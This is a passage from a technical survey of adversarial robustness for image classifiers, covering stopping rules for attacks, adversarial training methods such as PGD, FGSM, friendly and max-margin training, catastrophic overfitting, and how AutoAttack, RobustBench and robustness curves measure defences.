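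Further steps after the first crossing can improve transfer by moving the example deeper into the wrong class, but they can also reduce it by adapting the example to peculiarities of one network. According to Demontis and colleagues, the balance depends partly on the substitute network. A complex substitute can have an irregular loss with many local peaks, and an attack may end on a peak that other networks lack, even networks of the same design trained on different data. Simpler models usually have a smoother loss and make better substitutes. Running the attack from more than one starting point also helps transfer.

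### Choosing a stopping rule for the purpose

An attack used to measure the distance to the boundary should return the smallest perturbation that changes the class. Any extra confidence makes the distance look too large, by 24 to 50% under the 90% threshold. DeepFool's rule gives a quick estimate, and attacks that keep searching after the first crossing give a better one. The evaluator must also decide whether to count only images that a file can store. This choice changes what is being measured, and DDN's average on the same network is 0.28 without rounding and 0.43 with it.

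An attack should continue past the boundary if its examples need to keep working after processing or on another network. It can use a fixed perturbation size or stop at a chosen margin in logits, as with κ. Another option, which takes little computation, is to multiply a finished DeepFool perturbation by a larger factor. Das and colleagues mention earlier work that did this, but they chose not to because the result would no longer be what DeepFool is designed to find.

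The photograph test shows why confidence on the original network is a poor measure of durability. An attacker who expects resizing or compression can include it in the attack, and one who expects a different network can check the examples on several substitutes. A defender who tests resizing or compression only against DeepFool, or against Carlini-Wagner with κ = 0, is likely to overestimate the protection it gives.

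## Training on examples from each kind of attack

Adversarial training means attacking a network as it learns and training it to label the altered images correctly. Small perturbations may barely move the decision boundary, while large ones can reduce accuracy on ordinary images or even change what a picture shows.

### The DeepFool fine-tuning test

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained each of their four MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set) at half the learning rate. They did this separately with images altered by DeepFool, images altered by FGSM and the original images. The two adversarial versions used only altered images, and these were the same in all five epochs. The table shows the error on ordinary test images afterwards.

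| Network | Original images | DeepFool images | FGSM images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.0% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| Network in Network, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Training for more epochs on the original images did not change the error. Training on DeepFool's images slightly reduced the error on every network, and training on FGSM's images increased it. Training on DeepFool's images also raised the average size of the perturbation needed to fool the network, by 50% on the MNIST networks and about 40% on Network in Network. Training on FGSM's images sometimes lowered that size.

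This comparison partly reflects size, because FGSM's perturbations were about four to five times longer than DeepFool's on these networks. To test the effect of size alone, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training, keeping their direction the same. The resulting network was less robust than the one trained on the original perturbations. They suggest that a large perturbation can change the digit itself. For example, it can make a 1 look like a 7 while the training label is still 1.

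Goodfellow and colleagues found that training with FGSM reduced the test error on MNIST from 0.94% to 0.84%. However, their loss combined clean and altered images, so the network also learned from unaltered digits.

DeepFool both produced the training images and measured the improvement in robustness, which weakens the results. A network could become harder for DeepFool to attack without its true minimal distances growing by as much. The paper demonstrates this problem for FGSM, which, after a gentler round of training on FGSM images, exaggerated the gain in robustness and missed an initial loss that DeepFool detected. The paper includes no similar check of the DeepFool-trained networks with a different attack.

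### Why PGD training became standard

Mądry and colleagues instead trained networks to withstand every perturbation within a fixed budget. They posed the problem as

> minimise, over the network's weights, the average of the highest loss L(x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For each batch of images, Madry et al. ran PGD from a random starting point within the allowed perturbation size, then updated the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. They generated new altered images for every batch, so the attack always targeted the current network. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. If the attack finds the highest loss, the gradient at that point also gives a direction that reduces the highest loss. The theorem does not strictly apply to ReLU networks or to an imperfect attack, but the method worked in practice.

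If the highest loss within ε is low enough, the network classifies every image within ε correctly. Classifying a boundary example correctly requires much less. Suppose an image is 0.1 from the boundary and the budget ε is 0.5. DeepFool overshoots the boundary by 2%, so its example lies 0.102 from the image. The network only has to move the boundary just past that example to classify it correctly, which leaves robust accuracy at 0.5 unchanged. If each round of training moved the boundary only just past a new DeepFool example, it would take 82 rounds to reach 0.5. Real weight updates can move the boundary further than necessary, but only new examples can keep pushing it outwards, and the 2015 fine-tuning test reused its old ones.

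Full robustness within the budget is hard to achieve. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training, but only 87.3% after PGD training with ε = 8 levels. Some small networks they trained with PGD learned to predict the same class for every image. PGD training is also slow because it runs several attack steps before each weight update, seven in the case of CIFAR-10.

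### How FGSM training collapses

FGSM needs only one attack step, so training with it would be much faster than with a multi-step attack. Mądry and colleagues had found that FGSM training at large ε gave no robustness against PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter traced such failures in *Fast is better than free* (2020) to a sudden collapse they named catastrophic overfitting. Within a few epochs, a fairly robust network loses almost all its robustness to PGD but still resists FGSM.

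They trained CIFAR-10 networks with ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| The same, with training halted at the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step ε | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
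| FGSM from a random start, step 1.25ε | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM from a random start, step 2ε | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| PGD, 7 steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the collapse, since both failed networks score about as well as the successful ones. Wong and colleagues therefore test a small batch of training images with five steps of PGD after each epoch and stop training if accuracy suddenly drops. They describe FGSM training with a random start as equally effective as PGD training, but in their table PGD training is 4.6 points better when it uses the same techniques to speed up training.

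One suggested explanation for the collapse is that FGSM, when started from the original image, changes each pixel value by exactly −ε, 0 or ε. The network can then learn to classify those points correctly while still misclassifying points closer to the original image.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2021), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, tracked a collapse almost batch by batch. First, steps of any length in the FGSM direction stopped fooling the network, and its accuracy under PGD fell to zero. Later, a misclassified region formed between the original image and the end of the full FGSM step. Accuracy was lowest at about 20% of the step's length and rose again beyond that, so the full step passed over the region. By this stage, FGSM no longer produced useful training examples, which explains why such networks rarely recover without help.

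A random start makes the collapse less likely but does not rule it out. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that a random start mainly makes the perturbation smaller, and that the randomness itself is unimportant. It proposes GradAlign, a penalty that keeps gradients pointing in similar directions throughout the allowed region, so that one step remains a good approximation.

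Perturbation size cannot be the whole explanation, though. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli removed the clipping after the random start and the FGSM step, which made the perturbations larger. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 43.57% to 47.56%, and training avoided collapse up to 11/255 instead of 8/255.

Another fix, in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), checks for a collapse every 20 batches and switches to PGD training until the network recovers. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews several later fixes, including starting points that are learned or based on earlier epochs, and concludes that they still do not adequately explain the mechanism.

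### One-step DeepFool training also collapses

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also trained networks on examples made with a single step of ℓ∞ DeepFool. This attack stops even if the class has not changed, so it keeps DeepFool's step length but not its stopping rule.

At ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this training collapsed too. Accuracy under PGD began to fall around epoch 36 and reached zero around epoch 65, whereas the FGSM-trained network collapsed almost within one epoch. The cause was also different, because DeepFool's perturbations became too short to fool the network. Longer perturbations remained more effective than shorter ones, and no misclassified region appeared partway along the step. A steep gradient near the image can make the boundary seem closer than it is. Full DeepFool would correct this error by taking another step, which the one-step version doesn't do.

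One-step DeepFool training did not collapse at 6/255. Adding a random start prevented collapse even at 16/255, but did not give the best robust accuracy. Adapting the step length therefore doesn't make one-step training safe.

Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli also describe a change to FGSM training, proposed by other researchers, that tries shorter versions of the FGSM step and trains on the example from the shortest step that changes the class. This can find the misclassified region that the full step jumps over, but it needs extra forward passes.

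### Friendly adversarial training: stopping PGD near the crossing

Stopping the attack early can also help PGD training. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argue that full PGD often pushes images so far into the region of another class that the network has trouble learning their original labels. Their method, friendly adversarial training, looks for the image with the lowest loss among those misclassified by at least a small margin. If the attack fails to change the class, the method uses the image with the highest loss it can find, as ordinary PGD training does.

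The method runs PGD within a fixed budget and stops τ steps after the first misclassification. With τ = 0, it stops as soon as the example is misclassified. If τ equals the maximum number of steps, the method becomes ordinary PGD training. In tests on two networks, increasing τ from zero improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy somewhat. Above τ = 2, clean accuracy continued to fall while robust accuracy stayed about level, so Zhang and colleagues recommend values from 0 to 3.

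The results cover the method alone and combined with TRADES, which adds a penalty to the clean loss for predictions that change under attack. They are for large CIFAR-10 networks attacked with a budget of about 8/255. The attack in the last column uses PGD steps with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which compares logits.

| Training method | Clean images | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner loss |
|---|---|---|---|
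| PGD training | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly, training ε = 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly, training ε = 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES, training ε = 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| Friendly TRADES, training ε = 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At a training budget of 8/255, early stopping raised clean accuracy by about two points and left robustness almost unchanged. Doubling the training budget removed that gain but increased robustness. Some of the extra robustness was specific to PGD, since the improvement over PGD training was 4.1 points under PGD but only 1.9 under the Carlini-Wagner loss. With TRADES, the larger budget gained 0.5 points under PGD and lost 0.1 under the Carlini-Wagner loss. The baseline figures come from earlier papers, so differences this small mean little.

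Early stopping also made it possible to train with larger values of ε. In tests on a smaller network, ordinary PGD training failed above ε = 0.06, or about 15/255, while friendly training still worked. But above about 0.075, networks trained by either method did poorly against attacks using the Carlini-Wagner loss.

The method also takes less computation, particularly early in training, when the network is easy to fool and PGD stops after few steps. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to change the class, so the training examples become harder without a preset schedule. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) combines the same rule (τ = 2) with a method that gives more weight to vulnerable images.

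### Max-margin training: a separate budget for each image

Friendly training varies the number of steps but uses one maximum perturbation size for all images. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) gives each image its own maximum. Its max-margin training is designed to increase the margin, the distance from each image to the decision boundary.

Training with a fixed budget ε can fail to move the decision boundary away from an image. Suppose the boundary is 0.1 from the image and ε is 0.5. At the worst point within the budget, the wrong class leads by 3 logits. A weight update might reduce this lead to 2 and still move the boundary closer, from 0.1 to 0.08. The highest loss within the budget has fallen, but a smaller perturbation now fools the network. The guarantee behind PGD training applies only once the network classifies every point within ε of the image correctly. Lowering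 the loss at the nearest boundary point, by contrast, moves the boundary away from the image if the weight update is small enough.

For each image the network classifies correctly, max-margin training does the following:

1. Run PGD with the budget stored for that image.
2. Search along the resulting direction by bisection, inwards if PGD succeeded and outwards if it failed, to find the boundary.
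3. Store the distance found as the image's next budget.
4. Train on the boundary point if the distance is below a chosen limit.

If the network misclassifies an image, the method trains on the unaltered image. For correctly classified images, it adds the loss on the unaltered image to the loss at the boundary point, because training on boundary points alone made the loss so flat that the boundary was hard to find with PGD.

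Ding and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks with 320 attacks per image, made up of repeated PGD attacks and examples transferred from the other networks in the study. They counted an image as robust only if all 320 failed.

| Training method | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 85.1% | 67.7% | 46.5% | 26.6% | 12.3% |
| PGD, ε = 16/255 | 68.9% | 58.0% | 46.1% | 33.6% | 22.7% |
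| PGD, ε = 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.6% | 10.3% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Max-margin, limit 12/255 | 88.6% | 68.0% | 43.4% | 24.1% | 11.5% |
| Max-margin, limit 32/255 | 84.4% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 31.5% | 18.9% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% | 33.0% | 18.2% |

Max-margin training is much less sensitive to its main setting than PGD training is. PGD training at 24/255 produced a network no better than guessing, while max-margin training worked even with a limit of 32/255. Ding and colleagues also prevented the failure at 24/255 with a simpler change, increasing the PGD budget gradually over the first 50 epochs. The resulting network reached 58.4% clean accuracy and 41.1% robust accuracy at 8/255.

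TRADES, which uses a fixed budget, does better than both max-margin networks at every attack size up to 12/255, so the table does not show that per-image budgets are best overall. The max-margin network with the larger limit is ahead of TRADES only for larger perturbations, and by less than a percentage point at 16/255. AutoAttack later reduced this max-margin network's accuracy at 8/255 from 47.2% to 41.4%, below the 44.0% of a PGD-trained network.

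There is better evidence that per-image budgets help vulnerable images. In a separate ℓ2 experiment, Ding and colleagues used 1,000 steps of the DDN attack to measure the distance to the boundary for 500 training images. After PGD training with a budget of 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training. PGD training had moved the boundary further away from images that were already robust but had moved it little for many of the others.

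### Training on minimum-norm examples in newer work

Work from 2025 and 2026, including *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* and *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, still evaluates trained networks at fixed budgets. These tests measure robustness only at the chosen budget, so the result doesn't improve when the decision boundary moves from just beyond that budget to much further away.

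In the 2024 version of their SuperDeepFool paper, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example of how much this can matter. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on clean images for 200 epochs, then on SuperDeepFool examples for 60 more. They limited each attack to six iterations and each perturbation to an ℓ2 size of 2.6. They compared the resulting network with one that Rony and colleagues had trained on DDN examples.

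| Measure | SuperDeepFool training | DDN training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| Median distance found by SuperDeepFool | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| Median distance found by DDN | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| Median distance found by ALMA | 1.06 | 0.71 |
| Median distance found by FMN | 1.43 | 1.43 |

Unlike the 2015 test, this one measures robustness with attacks that weren't used to train the new network. The improvement is also large when measured with DDN and ALMA, so it isn't just an adaptation to SuperDeepFool. The median doesn't differ when measured with FMN, but FMN's perturbations are much larger than those of the other attacks, so it estimates the distances poorly.

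The median distance to the boundary rose by almost 40%, but robust accuracy under AutoAttack at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 improved by only 0.6%. Most of the increase in distance must therefore have come from images already more than 0.5 from the boundary. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, robust accuracy improved by about 8.4%.

Both networks trained on minimum-norm examples, so the comparison shows that a more accurate attack can improve this kind of training, but not that it is better than PGD training with a fixed budget. For a network that only has to withstand one known budget, the evidence more directly supports early-stopped PGD, mainly because it preserves clean accuracy. Per-image budgets are more useful when the size of future attacks is unknown.

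## Measuring robustness at one budget or across all sizes

SuperDeepFool training gave barely higher robust accuracy than DDN training at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, although it moved the decision boundary much further from a typical image. Most published comparisons of defences test at a single budget.

### RobustBench and AutoAttack

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended image classifiers, and *VanillaBench* (2026) calls it the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set its budgets at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. They test submitted networks themselves, using AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced together with APGD. AutoAttack runs four attacks in this order:

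1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss, for 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio loss. It makes nine runs of 100 steps, each aimed at one of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, the minimum-norm attack that pulls its steps towards the original image. It also makes nine runs of 100 steps, aimed at the same classes.
4. Square Attack, a black-box attack that sees the network's scores but not its gradients. It searches at random, using up to 5,000 queries.

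An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail to fool the network within ε. FAB does not need ε to find its perturbation, so the attack counts as successful if that perturbation is within ε.

Each attack in AutoAttack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. A step of APGD takes two queries and a step of FAB takes three, so an image needs about 200 + 1,800 + 2,700 + 5,000 = 9,700 queries if every attack fails, and about 200 if the first one succeeds. In tests by Scionis and colleagues, AutoAttack averaged 195 queries per image on a network with 0% robust accuracy and 7,566 on a network with 77.1%.

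Before AutoAttack, researchers usually chose the attacks for testing their own defences. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from published papers. On all but one, they found a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, and on 13 the difference was more than ten percentage points.

### Why evaluators share one budget

A fixed budget, ε, sets the largest perturbation the network must withstand. Croce and colleagues took their values of ε from earlier researchers, who had chosen them so that an image's true class should stay the same. Every network is tested at the same limit, so readers can compare scores from different papers.

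Measuring robustness at one budget also takes less computation. Once any attack finds an adversarial perturbation within ε, the evaluator can move on to the next image. To measure a minimal distance, the attack has to keep searching after a success, because a smaller adversarial perturbation may exist.

The drawback of testing at one budget is that researchers can tune a defence to it. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, plotted robustness curves for networks trained at a particular ε. On MNIST and on a similar collection of clothing images, the slope changed near that ε. They read this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which training moves the boundary only just beyond the tested budget.

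### When two curves cross

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting the whole curve instead of single points, mainly because two networks' curves can cross, so the network that is more robust at one budget may be less robust at another.

Risse and colleagues found several crossings between the robustness curves of small CIFAR-10 networks. The table shows their ℓ∞ error rates converted to robust accuracies. Robust-loss training optimises a provable bound on the loss, and margin training pushes the decision boundary away from the training images.

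| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust-loss training | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin and adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin training for two norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is best at 1/255 and worst at 8/255. All three budgets lie within the range that CIFAR-10 papers normally use, so a researcher could make either adversarial training or robust-loss training look better by choosing ε.

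Risse and colleagues also prove that two curves can cross any number of times. For any two separate sets of budgets, they can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second at every budget in the other. Experiments are needed to find out how often this happens among real defences.

Of the 22 papers on robustness that they examined from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported results at a single budget.

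### One run for every budget

One run of a minimum-norm attack gives the whole curve, while a fixed-budget attack has to run again for every point. The evaluator can save some of that work by skipping images on which the attack already succeeded at a smaller budget.

Croce and Hein note that an evaluator with a fixed list of budgets can speed up FAB too, by stopping as soon as it finds an adversarial perturbation within the smallest budget. But they consider the complete curve of robust accuracy across budgets the most interesting result for real applications, even though their AutoAttack reports only one point on it.

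### Minimum-norm ensembles against AutoAttack

In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues tested whether a combination of minimum-norm attacks could replace AutoAttack. They used 30 defended networks (20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet), with 1,000 images for each. Their pool contained seven minimum-norm attacks, including FMN, DDN, ALMA and APGD-min. All seven could target particular wrong classes, and all except DDN and ALMA could also start from random points.

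They used 17 of the networks to decide how to divide 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image among these attacks. Each resulting ensemble keeps the smallest perturbation that any of its attacks finds. Each larger ensemble extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with 4,000 queries and continue the same run later.

Scionis and colleagues used the remaining 13 networks for testing. AutoAttack does not return minimal distances, so they ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. They then scored both curves with AttackBench's optimality score. The table shows the results for the ensembles with 12,000 queries.

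| Norm | At the standard ε, ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack | Average lead at the standard ε | Over the whole curve, ensemble matches or beats AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 10 of 13 | Ensemble, by 0.6 points | 13 of 13 |
| ℓ2 | 13 of 13 | Ensemble, by 1.5 points | 12 of 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 5 of 13 | AutoAttack, by 0.2 points | 10 of 13 |

The ensembles are clearly stronger than AutoAttack in ℓ2. On one ImageNet network, AutoAttack left 20.3% of the images correctly classified and the ensemble left 15.5%. Even with 4,000 queries, the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack at the standard ε on all 13 networks.

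In ℓ∞, AutoAttack remains slightly better at the budget it targets. Four of the ensemble's five results there are ties, and it found a lower robust accuracy on only one network. Its losses are at most 0.9 points. Scionis and colleagues note that they chose the ensembles to do well over complete curves, so the ensembles may do less well at any particular ε.

Over the whole ℓ∞ curve, the ensembles average 99.6% and AutoAttack averages 99.2%. This difference is too small to matter much, and part of it may come from drawing straight lines between AutoAttack's ten points.

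AutoAttack needs fewer queries when a network is weak, for example 372 per image on an ImageNet network with a robust accuracy of 2.2% in ℓ2. On a strong network it uses about 7,000 queries for a single budget, while the whole curve takes 12,000, less than twice as many.

### How much the ranking of defences changes

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences with AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defences moved at least five places as ε varied. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all ten defences moved at least two places.

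Some of these changes in rank mean little because the networks' accuracies are close. At ε = 0.5 in ℓ2, five of the CIFAR-10 networks have robust accuracies between 64.2% and 65.8%. With 1,000 test images, that is a difference of 16 images, so a small change in ε can move a network several places.

Other changes are large. Scionis and colleagues introduced a score for ranking defences without choosing an ε, based on the area under the robustness curve. For each image, they take the largest distance achieved by any network in the comparison. These distances give the curve of a hypothetical best defence, and a network's score is the area under its own curve divided by the area under that one. The table compares this score with AutoAttack's result for four of the CIFAR-10 networks in ℓ2.

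| Perturbations used in training | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Place | Area score | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 77.1% | 1 | 82.0% | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | 71.1% | 4 | 59.5% | 8 |
| ℓ1 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9% | 3 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 58.9% | 16 | 60.4% | 7 |

The network trained against ℓ1 perturbations rises from 14th place to third. It fails on more images at 0.5 than most of the others, but its accuracy falls more slowly as the perturbations grow.

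In ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, by contrast, the two rankings are almost the same. Apart from ties, only the five best networks change order. Among all 30 defences, Scionis and colleagues observed one pair whose ℓ∞ curves cross beyond the standard ε. The results probably differ between the norms because 12 of the 20 CIFAR-10 networks were trained to resist ℓ∞ perturbations and only four were trained specifically against ℓ2 ones. A single budget is therefore a reasonable summary only when all the networks were trained against the same kind of attack.

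The norm matters at least as much as the budget. The CIFAR-10 network with the highest area score in ℓ∞ comes 16th in ℓ2.

### What an area score leaves out

The area under a robustness curve equals the average minimal distance, if images that the network already gets wrong count as zero. The five images in the first section had distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.5, so the area under their curve is 0.7.

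Suppose a second network has a distance of 0.6 on all five images. Its area is 0.6, so it ranks below the first network. But at a budget of 0.5 it gets all five images right, while the first network gets only two.

The area score avoids choosing one ε by weighting every size equally, including sizes that no attacker could use unnoticed or that change what the picture shows. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the area hides whether a defence does better against small or large perturbations, and advise readers to consider which sizes matter for their purpose. Risse and colleagues similarly note that when any two curves cross, someone still has to judge which perturbations count as small.

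A curve measured with only part of the query budget can be enough to reject a defence. More queries can only lower a measured curve, so if a new network's curve after 4,000 queries lies entirely below an established network's curve after 12,000, it will still lie below it when both have had 12,000. Scionis and colleagues show such a case in ℓ∞, where the evaluator can skip the remaining 8,000 queries. The established network's true robustness may still be lower than its measured curve suggests.

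### The attack's computing budget

Measured robustness depends on how long the attack runs as well as on ε. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, tested 42 pretrained image networks, each with a newly trained final layer. They kept the ℓ2 budget at 0.25 and increased PGD from 10 to 200 steps, with five restarts for each of two step lengths.

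ViT-B/16 still classified 60.1% of its originally correct images correctly after 10 attack steps, but only 8.4% after 200. Another network's score fell by only 2.0 percentage points between 10 and 200 steps. Across the 42 networks, the score after 10 steps was unrelated to the size of the later fall (rank correlation −0.006). The 200-step test took 41 hours on a graphics card, compared with about two hours for the 10-step test.

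The short test did give some warning of later accuracy losses. For each image, Huang and colleagues measured how much further ten-step PGD reduced the logit gap than a single full-size step did. They divided this difference by the reduction that a linear approximation predicts, to remove the effect of logit scale. Networks with larger values tended to lose more accuracy later, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

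This makes sense if a large gain from the first ten steps indicates a strongly curved boundary, where a longer search can find still better directions. If an evaluator could run the long test on only 11 networks and chose those with the largest values, all 11 would have been among the 17 that lost at least 20 points. Choosing by the short test's accuracy would have found five of the 17.

Falls this large may be less common among networks trained to resist attacks. Doldo and colleagues found that when PGD succeeded on such networks, it usually needed only two or three steps.

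### Gradient masking and the scale of the logits

With some networks, extra steps do not help because of gradient masking, in which the gradient gives the attack no useful direction.

The simplest cause is the scale of the logits. If the true class leads by 5 logits in a two-class classifier, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is the probability of the wrong class, 0.0067, times the difference between the gradients of the two logits. Multiplying both logits by 100 changes no prediction and no distance to the boundary, but it raises the lead to 500 and reduces the probability of the wrong class to about 10⁻²¹⁷.

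The 32-bit numbers that networks commonly use cannot represent a positive value below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores this probability as zero. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so PGD stays where it started however many steps it takes.

FAB, like DeepFool, divides the lead by the length of the gradient difference. If multiplying the logits by 100 raises the lead from 5 to 500, it also raises that length from, say, 1 to 100, so the estimated distance is still 5. Croce and Hein prove that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change the perturbation FAB returns.

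This advantage comes from the quantity the attack uses, not from searching for a minimum norm. The difference of logits ratio loss gives a fixed-budget attack the same protection. A minimum-norm attack built on the cross-entropy loss, such as DDN, can stall in the same way as PGD.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that classifiers for voting data, after ordinary training, often gave one of two classes a probability of exactly 1, and that two of the architectures produced zero gradients during attacks. The researchers traced the problem to limited numerical precision and solved it with a modified difference of logits ratio loss. The original loss needs a third-highest logit, which a two-class classifier does not have.

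### Why no single attack is safe

Insensitivity to scale removes only one cause of masking. The next table shows Croce and Hein's accuracy results for five CIFAR-10 networks under attack at a budget of about 8/255. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack. One network comes from Mądry and colleagues, and the others are defences by groups led by Pang, Atzmon, Chan and Xiao.

| Network | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four |
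|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Chan | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

On Mądry's network, the three gradient attacks agree to within half a point. On Pang's and Atzmon's, APGD with cross-entropy almost completely fails, but FAB succeeds. Dividing the logits of Atzmon's network by a constant made PGD much more effective, so that network has the scale problem.

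FAB did not fool Xiao's network on a single image, although the other attacks found perturbations for most of them. These are Croce and Hein's own results, and they show that the FAB paper's claim that the attack "does not suffer from gradient masking" is too strong. FAB still relies on gradients to locate the boundary, so it fails if they point the wrong way or are zero throughout the region.

Randomised defences cause another problem for minimum-norm attacks. A network with such a defence can give different answers to the same image, so an example that barely crosses the boundary may fool it on one run and not on the next. Croce and Hein therefore leave FAB out when they test randomised defences.

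RobustBench excludes the hardest cases: networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks with random components, and networks that solve an optimisation problem for each image. Croce and colleagues argue that such designs mostly make attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust, and that no standard test is reliable on them. The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues need a similar restriction, because all the attacks in them use gradients. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients, as a check.

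### Checks that reveal masking

A black-box attack should not beat attacks that use the gradients, since it has less information. If it does, the gradients are probably misleading. AutoAttack therefore prints a warning when Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the other three attacks have finished. Xiao's network prompted this rule. Its paper had reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. The warning was justified, because Croce and colleagues then reduced the figure to 7.4%, the lowest known, by restarting Square Attack 30 times.

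RobustBench treats its standard score, the accuracy under AutoAttack, as one of several upper bounds on a model's robust accuracy. It lists the best known robust accuracy next to that score and invites researchers to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence.

Another check is to increase ε. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. In the voting study, APGD's results on one network went both up and down as ε grew, which indicated that the attack was failing. Accuracy should also approach zero once the budget is large enough to destroy the picture. A whole curve of accuracy against ε shows whether an attack still fails at larger budgets, but Cinà and colleagues note that a success rate at one ε or a median distance does not.

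*Keep It Real* (2025) used this test on defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. It also replaced one compression model's gradient with random noise. The attack did about as well with the noise as with the real gradient, so the gradient contained almost no useful information. The researchers therefore attributed that model's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

An evaluator can also inspect the gradients directly. *DRIFT* (2025) measured their length and tested how well they predict the change in loss after a tiny step, using ten random directions per image. The median length was 1.67, and the predicted and actual changes agreed closely. Both measurements are necessary because, on a network with enormous logits, the gradient is zero and the loss barely changes after a tiny step, so the prediction is correct but useless for an attack. Passing both tests still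 does not rule out masking, because a gradient can be accurate close to the image and lead away from the nearest fooling perturbation.

### Choosing a measurement and reporting it

| Question | Suitable measurement |
|---|---|
| Does a network withstand an attacker with a known limit? | Robust accuracy at that ε, under several kinds of attack |
| How does a new defence compare with published ones? | AutoAttack at the standard ε, and any better result from an adaptive attack |
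| Is one network more robust than another at all sizes? | Both robustness curves, measured with the same attacks |
| How far is a typical image from the boundary? | The median of the smallest perturbations found |
| Which images are easiest to attack? | The smallest perturbation found for each image |
| Is every perturbation within ε harmless? | A certificate, since a failed attack cannot prove it |

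A report of any attack-based result should state the norm, the scale of the pixel values, the accuracy without an attack and the number of images. With 1,000 images, a robust accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about three points, and with 10,000 about one point. The report should also give the loss, the number of steps and restarts, and the queries per image, because results like those for ViT-B/16 cannot be interpreted without them. It should name the library and version because Cinà and colleagues found differences between implementations of the same attack.

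For a result at one budget, readers also need to know whether the defence was trained with the same ε. Testing at a slightly larger budget would show whether accuracy collapses just beyond the first one.

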